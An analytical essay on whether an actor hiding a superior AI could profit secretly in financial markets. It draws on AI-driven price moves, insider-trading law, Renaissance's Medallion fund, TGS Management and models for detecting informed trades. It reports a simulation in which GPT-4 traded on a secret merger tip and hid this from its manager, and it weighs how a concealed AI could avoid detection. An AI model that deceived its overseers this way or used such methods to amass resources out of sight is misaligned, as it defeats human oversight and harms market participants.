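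The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI published on Saturday described no immediate threat to the public, and Bitcoin rose to $44,600. Anyone who had shorted Bitcoin at the low because they knew an announcement of weaknesses was coming would have lost almost 8 percent. A laboratory employee who knew about the findings months earlier might have done much better. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a fall of more than 40 percent since early September.

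But there is no public evidence that AI has broken Bitcoin's cryptography. If the companies are right that the danger isn't immediate, an employee who knew this might have bought Bitcoin and lost money while others panicked. The size of the fall also depended on how much other traders had borrowed, which nobody could have learned from the mathematics. Forced closures of $4.48 billion of cryptocurrency positions in 24 hours, $3.66 billion of them bets on rising prices, pushed prices down further.

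It is too early to tell whether anyone who knew about the findings traded on them. Regulators often take months to examine trades made before a large price move.

### Betting without a release

All three events began when somebody made something public, which is a problem for an actor that wants to stay hidden. Suppose a laboratory secretly develops an AI that can do a lawyer's work and sells short the shares of legal database companies. While it hides the AI, law firms keep paying for the databases and the shares may even rise. The laboratory also pays a fee to borrow the shares for every month it waits. It can profit by releasing the AI, but then everyone knows the AI exists. This kind of trade therefore suits a laboratory that was going to release its product anyway, and would earn it some extra money on the day of the release.

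The laboratory could avoid some of this conflict by betting on its rivals' releases. If it is a year ahead, it knows that certain things are possible that outsiders still doubt, and it can expect its rivals to demonstrate some of them within a year or two. It can buy or sell shares on that expectation and keep its own AI secret, because the news will come from the rivals. But it doesn't control when they release their work, and they may take a different path or fail.

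A similar bet concerns interest rates. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that expectations of very advanced AI should raise long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Borrowers must then offer more to attract savings. In a simple version of the standard model,

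real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × growth) + yearly risk of extinction

If impatience is 1 percent, the dislike of uneven consumption is 1 and there is no extinction risk, growth of 2 percent a year gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish inferred from the low long-term rates of the early 2020s that investors did not expect AI to raise growth this much soon. An investor who did expect it could sell long-term government bonds short.

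The possible profit is large. A bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of $100 in 30 years costs about $55 when the real interest rate is 2 percent. If the rate rises to 5 percent soon afterwards, the price falls to about $23, so the owner loses 58 percent and a short seller gains. Government bond markets are also far bigger than the market for any one company's shares.

This is only a partial exception to the need for publicity, because investors still have to change their minds about AI, even if they learn nothing about the hidden actor. The bet can also fail for reasons unrelated to the secret. Wars, budget deficits and central banks all affect interest rates, and people who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Even a laboratory that is right about AI could lose money on the position for years before other investors agree with it.

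A hidden actor could instead benefit from low interest rates even if they never rise. It could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 2 percent and profit if its AI later earns a much higher return. But this is ordinary finance rather than trading, and a lender will want to know how the borrower expects to repay.

### An open bet on AI progress

The hedge fund Situational Awareness shows how profitable and dangerous it can be to trade on a view about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the fund and bets openly on his belief that AI will advance very fast. In an investor letter dated 24 November 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028*).

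The fund had gained 439 percent for the year by the end of June 2026. It then lost 65 percent after fees in the third quarter, which left it up 88.5 percent for the year to September. According to 每日经济新闻's *三季度巨亏65%后，“AI股神”仍极度看多* (2026), $100 invested in January had grown to about $539 by the end of June and fallen to about $189 by the end of September.

Most of the losses came in July, when the fund lost 67 percent. It had borrowed to buy AI shares. When the shares fell, its banks made margin calls, demanding more money to cover the loans, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. The fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, one of the largest hedge-fund companies.

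A made-up example shows how borrowing causes such a loss. A fund has $100 of its own and borrows $150 to buy $250 of shares. If the shares fall by 27 percent, they are worth $182.50. The fund still owes $150, so it has $32.50 left and has lost more than two thirds of its money. Its shares are now worth 5.6 times its own money, up from 2.5 times, although it has not bought any more. A further fall of 18 percent would leave it with nothing, so the banks want it to sell immediately.

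The fund managed more than $20 billion before the crisis. In mid-November it managed more than $10 billion, about $5 billion of it in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The third-quarter results also exclude a further fall in AI shares in October, and the fund had bought AI shares and options again before that fall, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. Aschenbrenner stopped borrowing and short selling after the July crisis, but he has discussed borrowing again with banks and investors.

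We can't infer much about Aschenbrenner's skill from these returns. AI shares tend to rise and fall together, so the fund made few independent bets in the sense of Grinold's formula, however many shares it owned. The fund also doesn't test the value of secret knowledge, since its founder publishes his views and had no need to hide them. A hidden actor with better information would face the same danger from borrowed money, and it would have to explain its positions to the banks that lent it money. Even Situational Awareness had trouble with this, as the bank Jefferies at first declined to be its broker because of concerns about how the fund hedged its risks.

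### When a state has the secret

A state's decisions can also move prices, and the state may keep a decision secret for months. The best evidence on what happens to prices in the meantime comes from American plans to overthrow foreign governments.

Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, studied five such operations, in Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile. In each country the government had seized property from a listed foreign company. The company could expect to get it back after a successful coup, so its shares should rise when investors learn that a coup has become more likely.

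The researchers used declassified documents to find 22 dates on which officials secretly made a coup more or less likely, for example by approving, funding or cancelling a plan. Most of the decisions were American, but some were British or Belgian. The researchers then measured each company's abnormal return, which is its alpha over a few days, and adjusted for exposure, the value of the seized property relative to the company's total market value.

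Shares in a company that had lost all its property would have risen by an average of 9.4 percent in the four days starting with a secret authorisation, and by more than 13 percent after 16 days. The real companies had lost an average of 17.9 percent of their property, so their shares rose by about 1.6 percent in four days, a gain of $160,000 on a $10 million position.

Several checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation. Of the 22 events, 18 had better returns than the typical four-day period before the seizures, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 200 attempts. The effect disappeared when Dube and colleagues shifted all the dates forwards or backwards by five to 40 days, but remained when they left out every day on which the *New York Times* had mentioned the country and its leader together. Trading volumes also rose around the secret decisions. Cuba was an exception,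 with no effect on prices, perhaps because newspapers had already reported so much about the planned invasion or because traders expected it to fail.

The most likely explanation is that people who knew about the plans traded on them or told others who did. The planners had many links to the companies. For example, Allen Dulles, who was director of the CIA when four of the five operations began, had been on the board of United Fruit, the company that lost its land in Guatemala. But the researchers could not identify the traders or find out exactly how the information leaked.

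A secret can earn money as it leaks, before the public knows about it, so the rule that it earns nothing until its effects become public has exceptions. In the study, prices also rose after authorisations of coups that the planners later cancelled. An early buyer could still have sold at a profit to people who heard the news later.

This doesn't help a hidden actor much, because the leak puts the secret at risk. The likelier problem for a state with a secret AI is that its own officials and contractors would trade on the secret for themselves. Each purchase would push prices toward the level the secret justified and leave less profit for the state. For the four successful coups, the secret authorisations together raised share prices about three times as much as the coups themselves. By the time the government acted, most of the profit had gone to people who already held the shares.

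### What the law allows

Trading on one's own secrets is often legal, especially in the United States. American law bans trading that deceives somebody to whom the trader owes a duty, but it does not ban trading merely because one side knows more. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Vincent Chiarella, a printer who had worked out the targets of takeover bids from documents he was printing and bought their shares, because he owed the sellers no duty to tell them what he knew. In 1997 the court ruled against James O'Hagan, a lawyer who had traded on the takeover plans of his firm's client. O'Hagan also owed the sellers no duty, but he had deceived his firm and its client, who had trusted him with the information.

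By this reasoning, an American laboratory can usually bet against another company before releasing a product that competes with it, because the information belongs to the laboratory. It cannot bet on information it has promised someone else to keep confidential, such as a chip supplier's unannounced product. An employee who makes the same bet without permission breaks the law even if the laboratory could have made it legally. The information doesn't have to be about the company the employee bets on. Matthew Panuwat, who worked for the drug company Medivation, bought options on a similar company after learning that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. In 2024 a jury found him liable for insider trading.

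Stricter rules apply when a company or its staff trade the company's own shares. In 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur found an enormous ore deposit in Canada and kept quiet while it bought the surrounding land, which is roughly what Hirshleifer thought Whitney should have done. In 1968 a federal appeals court accepted the land purchases as a legitimate reason for secrecy. But it ruled that employees who had bought the company's shares in the meantime had broken the law, because they owed a duty to the shareholders who sold to them.

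Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, the ban on insider trading depends on the kind of information a trader has, not on whether the trader owes anyone a duty. Inside information is precise and non-public, relates directly or indirectly to an issuer or a financial instrument, and would probably have a significant effect on the price if made public. A laboratory's secret plan to release a competitor to a listed company's main product could fit this definition. Anyone who has inside information, and knows or ought to know that it is inside information, may not trade on it. The regulation makes an exception for traders whose only inside information is their own decision to trade, but it has no equally clear exception for a decision to release a product.

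| Trade | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory trades on its own analysis of public data | Legal | Normally legal |
| A laboratory bets against a rival before releasing its own product | Usually legal, unless it breaks a duty to somebody | Possibly insider dealing |
| A listed laboratory trades its own shares before announcing a breakthrough | Illegal | Illegal |
| An employee secretly trades on the laboratory's plans | Illegal | Illegal if the plans are inside information |
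| An official trades privately on secret government plans | Illegal | Illegal if the plans are inside information |

The STOCK Act of 2012 made explicit that members of the US Congress and federal employees owe a duty of trust regarding information they get through their work. The European regulation exempts states when they trade for monetary, exchange-rate or debt policy, but it has no general exemption for a state trading to raise money for a secret project.

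All these rules depend on traders understanding and respecting them, which an AI might not do. In a 2023 simulation by the safety organisation Apollo Research, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader under pressure to make money. It traded on a tip about a secret merger and usually hid the reason from its manager.

The last step of Hirshleifer's plan, publicising the invention after placing the bet, can break the rules against market manipulation. In the United States, a trader may generally publish true information after taking a position, if the announcement is not misleading. A laboratory that exaggerated its AI to push down a rival's shares would be committing fraud. EU law goes further and also treats it as manipulation to take a position, publicly give an opinion about the instrument or its issuer, and profit from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. A laboratory that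 said its new product would ruin a competitor would have to disclose that it had bet on this outcome.

A company with shares listed in the EU must also publish inside information about itself as soon as possible. It may delay only if it has a legitimate reason, does not mislead the public and can keep the information confidential. American law has no such broad duty to publish, so a laboratory listed only in the United States could legally keep a breakthrough secret for longer, provided it did not trade its own shares or mislead investors in the meantime.

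## Two secretive trading firms: Medallion and TGS

Nobody has yet caught a laboratory trading secretly with a superior AI. The closest precedents are two American firms that have traded with computer models since the late 1980s and never published how the models work. Renaissance Technologies runs the Medallion Fund, which may have the best record of any investment fund. TGS Management earned its three founders enough to give away billions of dollars anonymously, and the firm got almost no press for 25 years.

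### How Medallion makes money

Jim Simons, who founded Renaissance, broke codes for the US government in the 1960s. While there, he and some colleagues tried to start a trading company, but their managers found out and the plan failed. He later ran the mathematics department at Stony Brook University, then left in 1978 to trade currencies from an office in a Long Island strip mall.

His first recruit was Leonard Baum, another codebreaker and co-inventor of the Baum–Welch algorithm, which works out how an unseen process behaves from the visible results it produces. In speech recognition, the words a person means to say are unseen, but the sounds can be measured. A trader can likewise treat prices as visible signs of an unseen condition of the market.

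Medallion opened in 1988 and almost failed. By April 1989 it had fallen about 30 percent from its peak. The mathematician James Ax, who ran the trading, wanted to carry on, but Simons overruled him and Ax left. A small team then spent six months rebuilding the system, and in 1990 the fund gained 55.9 percent after fees. In 1993 Renaissance hired Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who had worked on speech recognition at IBM. Brown's doctoral supervisor was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. Medallion is a fairly close precedent for an actor with superior AI, because people with unusual skill in machine learning applied it to trading long before most of their competitors did.

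According to Fortune (2024), Simons never explained in detail how the fund made its money, and rivals who built their own algorithms failed to match it. Outsiders do know that Medallion holds thousands of positions at a time, some of them bets on rising prices and others on falling ones. Bloomberg (2021) reports that Simons's team found that trades lasting from a few seconds to a few months worked best, because price moves are easier to predict over shorter periods, much as rain in the next hour is easier to forecast than a storm two weeks away.

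The 50.75 percent success rate in the earlier examples comes from Medallion. Mercer reportedly told a friend that the fund was right this often over millions of trades, according to Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*. The Tax Policy Center records that an expert witness told the US Senate that the Renaissance funds made more than 100,000 trades a day and more than 30 million a year.

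These trades can't all be independent bets. By Grinold's formula, 30 million independent bets at a skill of 0.015 would give an information ratio of about 82, and the fund would practically never have a losing day. It had 17 losing months between January 1993 and April 2005, about one in nine, and three losing quarters out of 49. If its returns followed a bell curve, those losses imply a Sharpe ratio of roughly 3 to 4. Ignoring costs and fees, a trader with the same skill would need only 40,000 to 70,000 independent bets a year to reach that ratio. The difference probably arises partly because the fund splits many of its bets into lots of small orders, and partly because many bets win or lose together.

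A ratio of 3 or 4 is still extraordinary, and it allowed Medallion to borrow on a scale that would ruin most funds. Renaissance could borrow $17 for every dollar it invested, according to Institutional Investor's summary of the Senate investigators' findings. Brown testified that without borrowing, the models "produce modest returns with very low volatility". At $17 to $1, a 2 percent gain on the whole portfolio is a 36 percent gain on the fund's own money, before interest. But a loss of about 5.6 percent wipes out that money, so Situational Awareness would not have survived an ordinary bad week with this much debt.

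### How good the record is

The best-known figures on Medallion's returns come from *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), a book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. From 1988 to 2018, the fund gained an average of 66 percent a year before fees and 39 percent after fees, and earned more than $100 billion in total. All its investors have been insiders since 2005, so much of the money from its very high fees has gone back to the people who paid them.

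Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at UCLA, analysed the same figures in a short paper and could not find a convincing explanation for them. He calculated that $100 invested at the start of 1988 would have grown to almost $399 million by the end of 2018 before fees, compared with $1,910 in the US stock market. He also calculated that an investor who knew at the start of every month whether shares would beat Treasury bills, and always held the better one, would have turned the same $100 into only $331,288. This investor would have earned less than Medallion, which was right 50.75 percent of the time, because he made only 12 decisions a year, all about the same market and without borrowed money.

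The $399 million is hypothetical, because the fund paid out profits instead of reinvesting them. A hedge-fund consultant quoted by Whyte also objected to comparing Medallion with ordinary investments. The consultant considers it a technology business that needs only a modest amount of capital and should be compared with high-speed trading firms such as Hudson River Trading. This helps explain Medallion's high percentage returns, but it doesn't change how much money the fund made.

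Nobody outside the firm can check the yearly returns, and the published figures differ. Those for 2008 range from 80 to 98 percent. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives a gain of 25 percent after fees for 2016, but according to Whyte the fund gained more than 29 percent after fees every year from 2010 to 2018. The often-repeated figure of 76 percent for 2020 comes from a single unnamed investor who spoke to Institutional Investor (2021). The magazine did not say whether it was before or after fees, and returns before and after fees differed by an average of 27 percentage points.

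Two other pieces of evidence suggest the overall picture is right. The US Labor Department allowed Renaissance's employees to put retirement savings into Medallion, free of fees. In 2013 these accounts reportedly grew from $86.6 million to $153 million, a gain of about 77 percent. According to one estimate, the fund's disputed method of paying less tax saved $6.8 billion over roughly a decade. It lowered the tax rate by about 20 percentage points, so the profits involved must have been around $34 billion. That is consistent with a total of $100 billion over three decades. We can be fairly sure that Medallion made several billion dollars a year, but less sure about any particular year.

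Medallion's most recent published result is a 30 percent gain in 2024 on about $12 billion, or some $3.6 billion. Hedgeweek cites a LinkedIn post by Zuckerman as its source. If the 30 percent is after fees, it is close to the fund's returns in its weaker years of the 2010s. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, predicted in 2020 that other firms would eventually work out Medallion's algorithms and compete the profits away. One slightly weak year is not enough to tell whether this has begun.

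### Keeping a method secret among 300 people

Renaissance's roughly 300 employees have kept its trading methods secret for more than 35 years. The main reason is probably that they would lose money by publishing the methods, since Medallion takes investments only from current and former employees and their families. Employees also stay for more than 14 years on average, according to InvestmentNews' *Renaissance Technologies*. Harvey thinks this long tenure matters a great deal, because people at other hedge funds often leave and take ideas with them.

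Employees also sign non-disclosure and non-compete agreements, and Renaissance enforces them. In 2003 it sued Millennium Management, a rival that had hired two of its researchers, Pavel Volfbeyn and Alexander Belopolsky. In 2007 Millennium agreed to dismiss them and pay Renaissance $20 million. The two had reportedly earned Millennium $100 million in the meantime. Some of what Renaissance's researchers knew was apparently valuable elsewhere, but the two who left did not create another fund as successful as Medallion.

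The profits were much less secret. By 2000, when outside clients still had money in the fund, a magazine profile had suggested that Simons might be the best money manager in the world. Renaissance stopped taking new outside money for Medallion in 1993 and bought out the last outsiders in 2005, so Medallion has since had no outside clients who could pass on its reports. Its returns still leaked during the market crash of 2020, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Medallion had gained 9.9 percent in March and 24 percent for the year up to 14 April, as Institutional Investor (2020) noted.

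In terms of the three levels of detection, people noticed Medallion's unusual profit and knew who earned it for most of its history. They also knew the general cause, since Renaissance openly described itself as a firm of scientists who traded with computer models. Only the details of those models stayed secret, and a rival would need Medallion's code, its data and probably several of its researchers to copy it. A hidden actor would instead have to conceal the existence of its superior AI, which an employee could reveal in one sentence.

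### The tax dispute

The most detailed public account of Medallion's operations came from a tax investigation. On 22 July 2014 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2014) published a report on basket options, a product that Deutsche Bank and Barclays had sold to hedge funds, and questioned Brown and other Renaissance executives about it. The arrangement worked like this:

1. The bank bought a large basket of shares and held it in its own name.
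2. Renaissance paid for an option whose value depended on the profit from the basket.
3. Renaissance's models decided what the bank bought and sold for the basket, often many times a day.
4. After more than a year, Renaissance cashed in the option. It reported one long-term gain, which was taxed at a lower rate than profits on shares held for less than a year.

The bank also supplied most of the money for the basket. Both sides treated this money as part of the option rather than as a loan, so the usual limits on borrowing to buy shares did not apply. The senators pointed out that the hedge funds had still paid financing fees for it. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2014), the senators recommended that the tax authority audit the funds and collect any unpaid tax.

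Hedge Fund Alpha's *Renaissance Defends ‘Basket Options’ In Front Of US Senate* reports that Brown said Deutsche Bank had proposed the options in the late 1990s and that tax had not been the main attraction. This is somewhat plausible, because options also limit the buyer's losses, which is valuable to anyone who borrows so much. But in September 2021 Simons, Mercer and other executives agreed to pay up to $7 billion in taxes and penalties, one of the largest settlements in IRS history.

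The banks executed and financed Medallion's trades, so they saw its profits in detail for years without telling the public. The senators made public Medallion's borrowing, number of trades and short holding times, but nobody could learn from these how to predict a price. A government can therefore learn a great deal about a secret trader's finances without understanding its methods, particularly if it is interested mainly in tax. The shares Medallion traded were in the banks' names, as they would be with some swaps, but the banks and the tax authority knew the profits were Medallion's.

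A hidden actor could avoid such a dispute by paying its taxes in full. But it would have to report a very large trading profit every year, so tax officials would know about it even if nobody else did.

### The same firm with more money

Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside clients, and they have done much worse than Medallion. The biggest is the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, which opened in 2005. Business Insider (2022) quotes a Bloomberg interview in which Nick Patterson, a former Renaissance executive, said the firm told clients from the start that the fund would trade differently from Medallion, but some did not believe it until 2020.

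| | Medallion | Institutional Equities Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Current and former employees and their families | Outside clients and some employees |
| Size in early 2020 | About $10 billion | Nearly $36 billion |
| Typical holding time | Seconds to a few months | Six months to a year |
| Borrowing | Up to $17 for each dollar invested, according to the 2014 Senate inquiry | Positions of about 2.5 times the clients' money |
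| Result in 2020 | +76% | −19% |
| Average yearly return | 39% after fees (1988–2018) | 9.1% (2005–2020) |

Two smaller outside funds lost 32 and 31 percent in 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm’s Rotten Run of Results*. They had managed about $15 billion and $14.3 billion before that year, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* (2025). Multiplying each fund's size by its return gives a combined loss of about $16 billion for the three outside funds and a gain of about $7.6 billion for Medallion.

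The results from 2020 alone do not show that a Medallion of $65 billion would have lost money too. The pandemic caused price movements unlike those in the historical data. Renaissance told clients that its models had hedged too little in the March crash and too much in the recovery. Medallion adapted faster because it held its positions for a much shorter time. The outside funds have also done well in other years. The Institutional Equities Fund gained 22.7 percent in 2024, and by the end of October 2026 it was up 12.3 percent for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

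The better evidence about capacity is the difference over the whole period, together with what the insiders did with their own money. Medallion grew from $3.3 billion in 2000 to about $6 billion in mid-2007 and $10 billion by 2010, then stayed at about that size for a decade because Renaissance paid out the profits every year. If the fund could have earned 39 percent on additional money, reinvesting the profits would have turned $10 billion into about $270 billion in ten years. The owners, who understood the strategy better than anyone, chose to withdraw the money and invest it elsewhere, presumably at far lower returns.

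Simons explained why in an interview in early 2019. After about 15 years the firm had realised that Medallion could manage only a limited amount of money without moving prices too much. The insiders limited their own investments as well as removing outside clients, and a wish to keep the best trades for themselves would explain only the removal.

Renaissance could not fully overcome the limit with talent either. Medallion and the outside funds shared software and senior managers, according to the investor who spoke to Institutional Investor. Trades lasting months can absorb much more money than trades lasting minutes, but forecasts over months are less reliable, and even Renaissance did not find nearly as good an edge there. A superior AI might do better at these slower trades. If it only did what Medallion does, it would probably earn several billion dollars a year while competing with Medallion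 for the same opportunities.

### TGS Management and the anonymous billions

TGS came much closer than Renaissance to hiding its profits. It is named after its founders, Frederick Taylor, David Gelbaum and Andrew Shechtel. They had worked at Princeton-Newport Partners, the first hedge fund to invest by mathematical methods, which closed in 1988 during a racketeering investigation. Nobody accused the three of wrongdoing, and in 1989 they started their own firm, taking many of the old fund's employees and investors with them.

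TGS practised statistical arbitrage, trading on patterns in the prices of many related shares at once. For example, if the shares of two similar oil companies usually move together and one falls 3 percent on a day without news, a computer buys that one, sells the other short and waits for the gap to shrink. Within a few years TGS had earned enough to pay back most of its outside investors, so there were few people left to whom it had to explain its trading.

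The founders hid their giving just as carefully. From 1999 to 2005, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler set up more than a dozen anonymous foundations for them, according to The Algemeiner's *Dozens of Jewish Charities Supported by Newly Revealed ‘$13 Billion Mystery Angels’* (2014), which draws on a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation. Limited liability companies, whose owners the public often can't look up, funded and controlled the foundations. One foundation was named Matan B'Seter, Hebrew for "anonymous gift" according to InfluenceWatch's *C. Frederick Taylor*.

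But American private foundations must file public tax returns that list their assets, their grants and the people who run them. In May 2014 the Businessweek reporter Zachary Mider used tax and charity filings to identify the donors. He traced hundreds of millions of dollars given to medical research back to two trusts that held $9.7 billion, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative organisation that investigates charities. The three founders had set up both trusts on the same day in 2002.

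Altogether they had directed more than $13 billion to good causes, according to The Daily Beast's *Fourth-Largest US Charity Discovered* (2014). Shechtel was spending over $100 million a year on research into Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, which was more than the US National Institutes of Health spent on it. People in the field knew that somebody was funding this research, and Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) describes how Mider linked the unknown donor to Shechtel and his hedge fund.

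So for 25 years the public did not know how large the profits were. TGS's brokers, banks, accountants and the tax authority must have known much more. In the late 1990s, TGS bought into several British investment funds under the name Sierra Trading Group to force a change that would make their shares more valuable, and the British press wrote about a secretive American "vulture fund". In 2001, TGS sent Congress a list of tax changes it wanted, including better treatment of donors who support research into rare diseases. Anyone who compared that list with the Huntington's donations would have had a strong hint that TGS was connected to them.

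No one has published TGS's returns, but the donations give a rough idea of its scale. They average about $500 million a year ($13 billion over 25 years). The trading profit could be lower, because some of this was presumably growth on money already in the trusts, or considerably higher, because the founders also kept some of their earnings. Still, it suggests that a small group can earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year from trading for decades before the public finds out. That would pay for a private research project, though it is far less than Medallion makes.

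The way the founders used their money exposed them. As far as we know, nobody found them by noticing an unusual pattern in share prices. A hidden actor would not have to set up a charity, but it would have to spend its profits on something, and large purchases are hard to hide. TGS almost completely disappeared from the news again after 2014, but in 2023 the property press reported that it had paid $240 million for 42 acres in Irvine, California, for a data centre.

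### What the two firms cannot tell us

Medallion and TGS both succeeded and both became known, so they may not be representative. Most people who try to beat the market with mathematics fail, and hardly anyone writes about them, so these two firms make a lasting edge look more common than it is. A firm that hid perfectly would also be missing from any list of examples. Before May 2014, a survey of secretive trading fortunes would have left out TGS's billions, and there could be others like it today. The two cases therefore show that some large profits can stay unnoticed for decades, but not how often this happens.

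They also had a long time. Simons began trading in 1978, and Medallion took until 2000 to reach $3.3 billion. A laboratory would need to become rich much faster, and would have less chance to learn from losses like those of 1989. A superior AI might shorten the research, but the laboratory would still have to build up capital and find banks willing to lend to it.

Both firms operated legally, although Renaissance's tax arrangements led to an enormous settlement. They could open accounts in their own names, borrow from large banks and recruit openly. TGS once outbid Renaissance and the hedge fund Citadel for a mathematics prodigy by offering $700,000 a year. Above all, neither firm had to hide its existence or its skill at trading. When researchers left Renaissance for a competitor, the firm could go to court to protect its secrets. A laboratory with a hidden AI could not do this without revealing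 to a judge that it had something to protect.

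## Can other traders tell that someone knows more?

Medallion and TGS profited for decades while keeping their models secret from rivals. The third premise is stricter, because it requires that other traders not even notice that someone knows more than they do. But an informed trader's orders push the price towards the value that only this trader knows.

### Hiding among other people's orders

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much a trader can earn from a secret before the price gives it away. In the simplest version, there is a single round of trading in one company's shares, with three kinds of participant:

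- The informed trader knows what a share will turn out to be worth, v. Everyone else knows only the current price, p₀, and the typical size of the gap between the two, which is the standard deviation σv.
- Noise traders together buy or sell a random number of shares. It averages zero and has a standard deviation of σu.
- The market maker sees the total of all orders but not who sent them. It sets the price equal to its best estimate of the value, because competition leaves it no profit on average.

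The solution takes five steps:

1. Suppose the market maker raises the price by λ dollars for each share of net buying. If the informed trader buys x shares, the average price will be p₀ + λx, since the noise traders' orders average zero.
2. The informed trader's expected profit is then (v − p₀ − λx)x. A bigger order earns the gap on more shares but also narrows the gap. The best order is x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which on average moves the price halfway to the true value. If β stands for the shares bought per dollar of gap, then β = 1/(2λ).
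3. The market maker expects this behaviour and has to judge how much information the total contains. The standard formula for estimating one quantity from another gives λ = βσv² / (β²σv² + σu²), the covariance of the orders with the value divided by the variance of the orders.
4. Only one pair of positive numbers satisfies both equations: β = σu/σv and λ = σv/(2σu).
5. With these numbers, the informed trader's profit, averaged over all possible values of the share, is σvσu/2.

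Suppose σv is $2 and σu is 1,000,000 shares. The market maker moves the price by one dollar per million shares. If a share priced at $50 is worth $52, the informed trader buys a million shares, pays $51 a share on average and makes $1 million. The average profit over all possible gaps between price and true value is also $1 million.

The trade removes only half of the market maker's uncertainty about the value, measured as variance. Its typical error falls from $2 to about $1.41, because it cannot tell whether a large total order came from the informed trader or from a pension fund that needed shares.

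The profit therefore depends on both how much the informed trader knows and how much other people trade. The informed trader's typical order is σu shares, the same size as the noise traders' combined order, however valuable the secret is. A trader with twice the knowledge buys no more shares but earns twice as much on each. If noise trading doubles, the trader can buy twice as many shares at the same average price. If nobody else trades, the secret is worthless, because the market maker knows that every order is informed. To make $10 billion a year, the trader in the example would need 10,000 such opportunities, each with a new secret. In real markets, the price moves roughly with the square root of an order's size rather than in proportion to it, but a bigger order still gets a worse price.

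Kyle's market maker knows from the start that somebody is informed, and the informed trader still makes money. A hidden actor might do better at first, because nobody suspects how much it knows. Suppose the market maker thinks that σv is $1 when it is really $2. It then moves the price by only 50 cents per million shares, and the informed trader's average profit rises from $1 million to $2 million. But the market maker loses $1.5 million of that, and market makers watch their results much more closely than pension funds do. Once the market maker corrects its estimate, the informed trader still earns $1 million on average.

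Kyle also let the informed trader spread the purchases over many rounds. When trading is continuous, the expected profit is double that of a single round, or $2 million in the example. The trader buys the first shares cheaply and pays more only for later ones. At any moment the trader's orders are small compared with the noise, but they keep pushing the price in the same direction while the noise traders' orders cancel out. The price therefore fully reflects what the trader knew only when trading ends.

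Competition reduces both the profit and the secrecy. If several traders know the same thing and do not cooperate, the single-round model with the same $2 and 1,000,000 shares gives these results:

| Informed traders | Profit of each | Total profit | Share of the information variance still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 1/2 |
| 2 | $471,000 | $943,000 | 1/3 |
| 10 | $57,000 | $575,000 | 1/11 |

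With many rounds of trading, the rivals also race to trade before each other, so the price adjusts much sooner. A hidden actor therefore stands to lose a lot of profit if even one competitor works out what it is doing and copies it.

### What known informed trades look like

Kyle's model suggests how to detect an informed trader. When one is active, market makers should protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices and by moving the price further in response to each order. Researchers have long used such measures as warning signs of informed trading. Testing the measures requires trades already known to be informed.

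Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, found informed trades in 1,725 reports filed from 2001 to 2010 by activist investors, who buy a large stake in a company to change how it is run. In the United States at that time, an investor with this aim had to file a report within ten days of acquiring more than 5 percent of a company's shares, and list all its trades of the previous 60 days. Activist investors know before anyone else that they are going to intervene, and share prices usually rise when others find out. The shares gained about 6 percent more than the market from ten days before the report to one day after it. The average investor made $1.13 million on a stake of $30 million.

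The measures expected to rise with informed trading fell instead. On days when the activists traded, the measured price impact was almost 30 percent below its average. Amihud's illiquidity measure, which compares the size of price changes with the amount of money traded, was more than 45 percent lower. Yet prices rose on those days, so the purchases had an effect that the measures did not detect. Small trades don't explain this, since the activists' share of all trading in the stock rose from about 5 percent to between 10 and 15 percent as the report approached.

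The main explanation is that the activists timed their purchases. They bought more when many other people were trading, and the calming effect of this noise trading outweighed the effect of their own orders. Fos gives a second reason. Activists often used limit orders, which are offers to buy at a stated price that stay open until somebody accepts them. An activist who buys this way earns the gap between the buying and selling prices instead of paying it, and looks to a statistician like someone supplying liquidity.

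Illegal insiders have more reason to hide than activists, who trade legally and know that they will soon have to report. Court documents also show exactly when the insiders traded. *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?* (Ahern, 2018) covers 410 events at 312 companies, drawn from all the insider trading cases that the US authorities filed between 2009 and 2013. About half the events were mergers and acquisitions, and more than a quarter were earnings announcements. None of the standard measures was significantly related to the insiders' trades until Ahern accounted for when the trades took place. When the news was only days away and the insiders could not wait for a busy day, nearly all the measures worked.

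But some of the insiders may have been in the sample only because the measures had detected them. FINRA, the American securities industry's own regulator, screens trading for unusual patterns and passes suspicious cases to the government. After Ahern allowed for this, only two measures still predicted insider trading: the imbalance between buying and selling, and the tendency of buying to follow buying, which is the pattern Kyle's patient trader leaves. In the published version of the study, Ahern reports that none of the standard measures works when the information is long-lasting.

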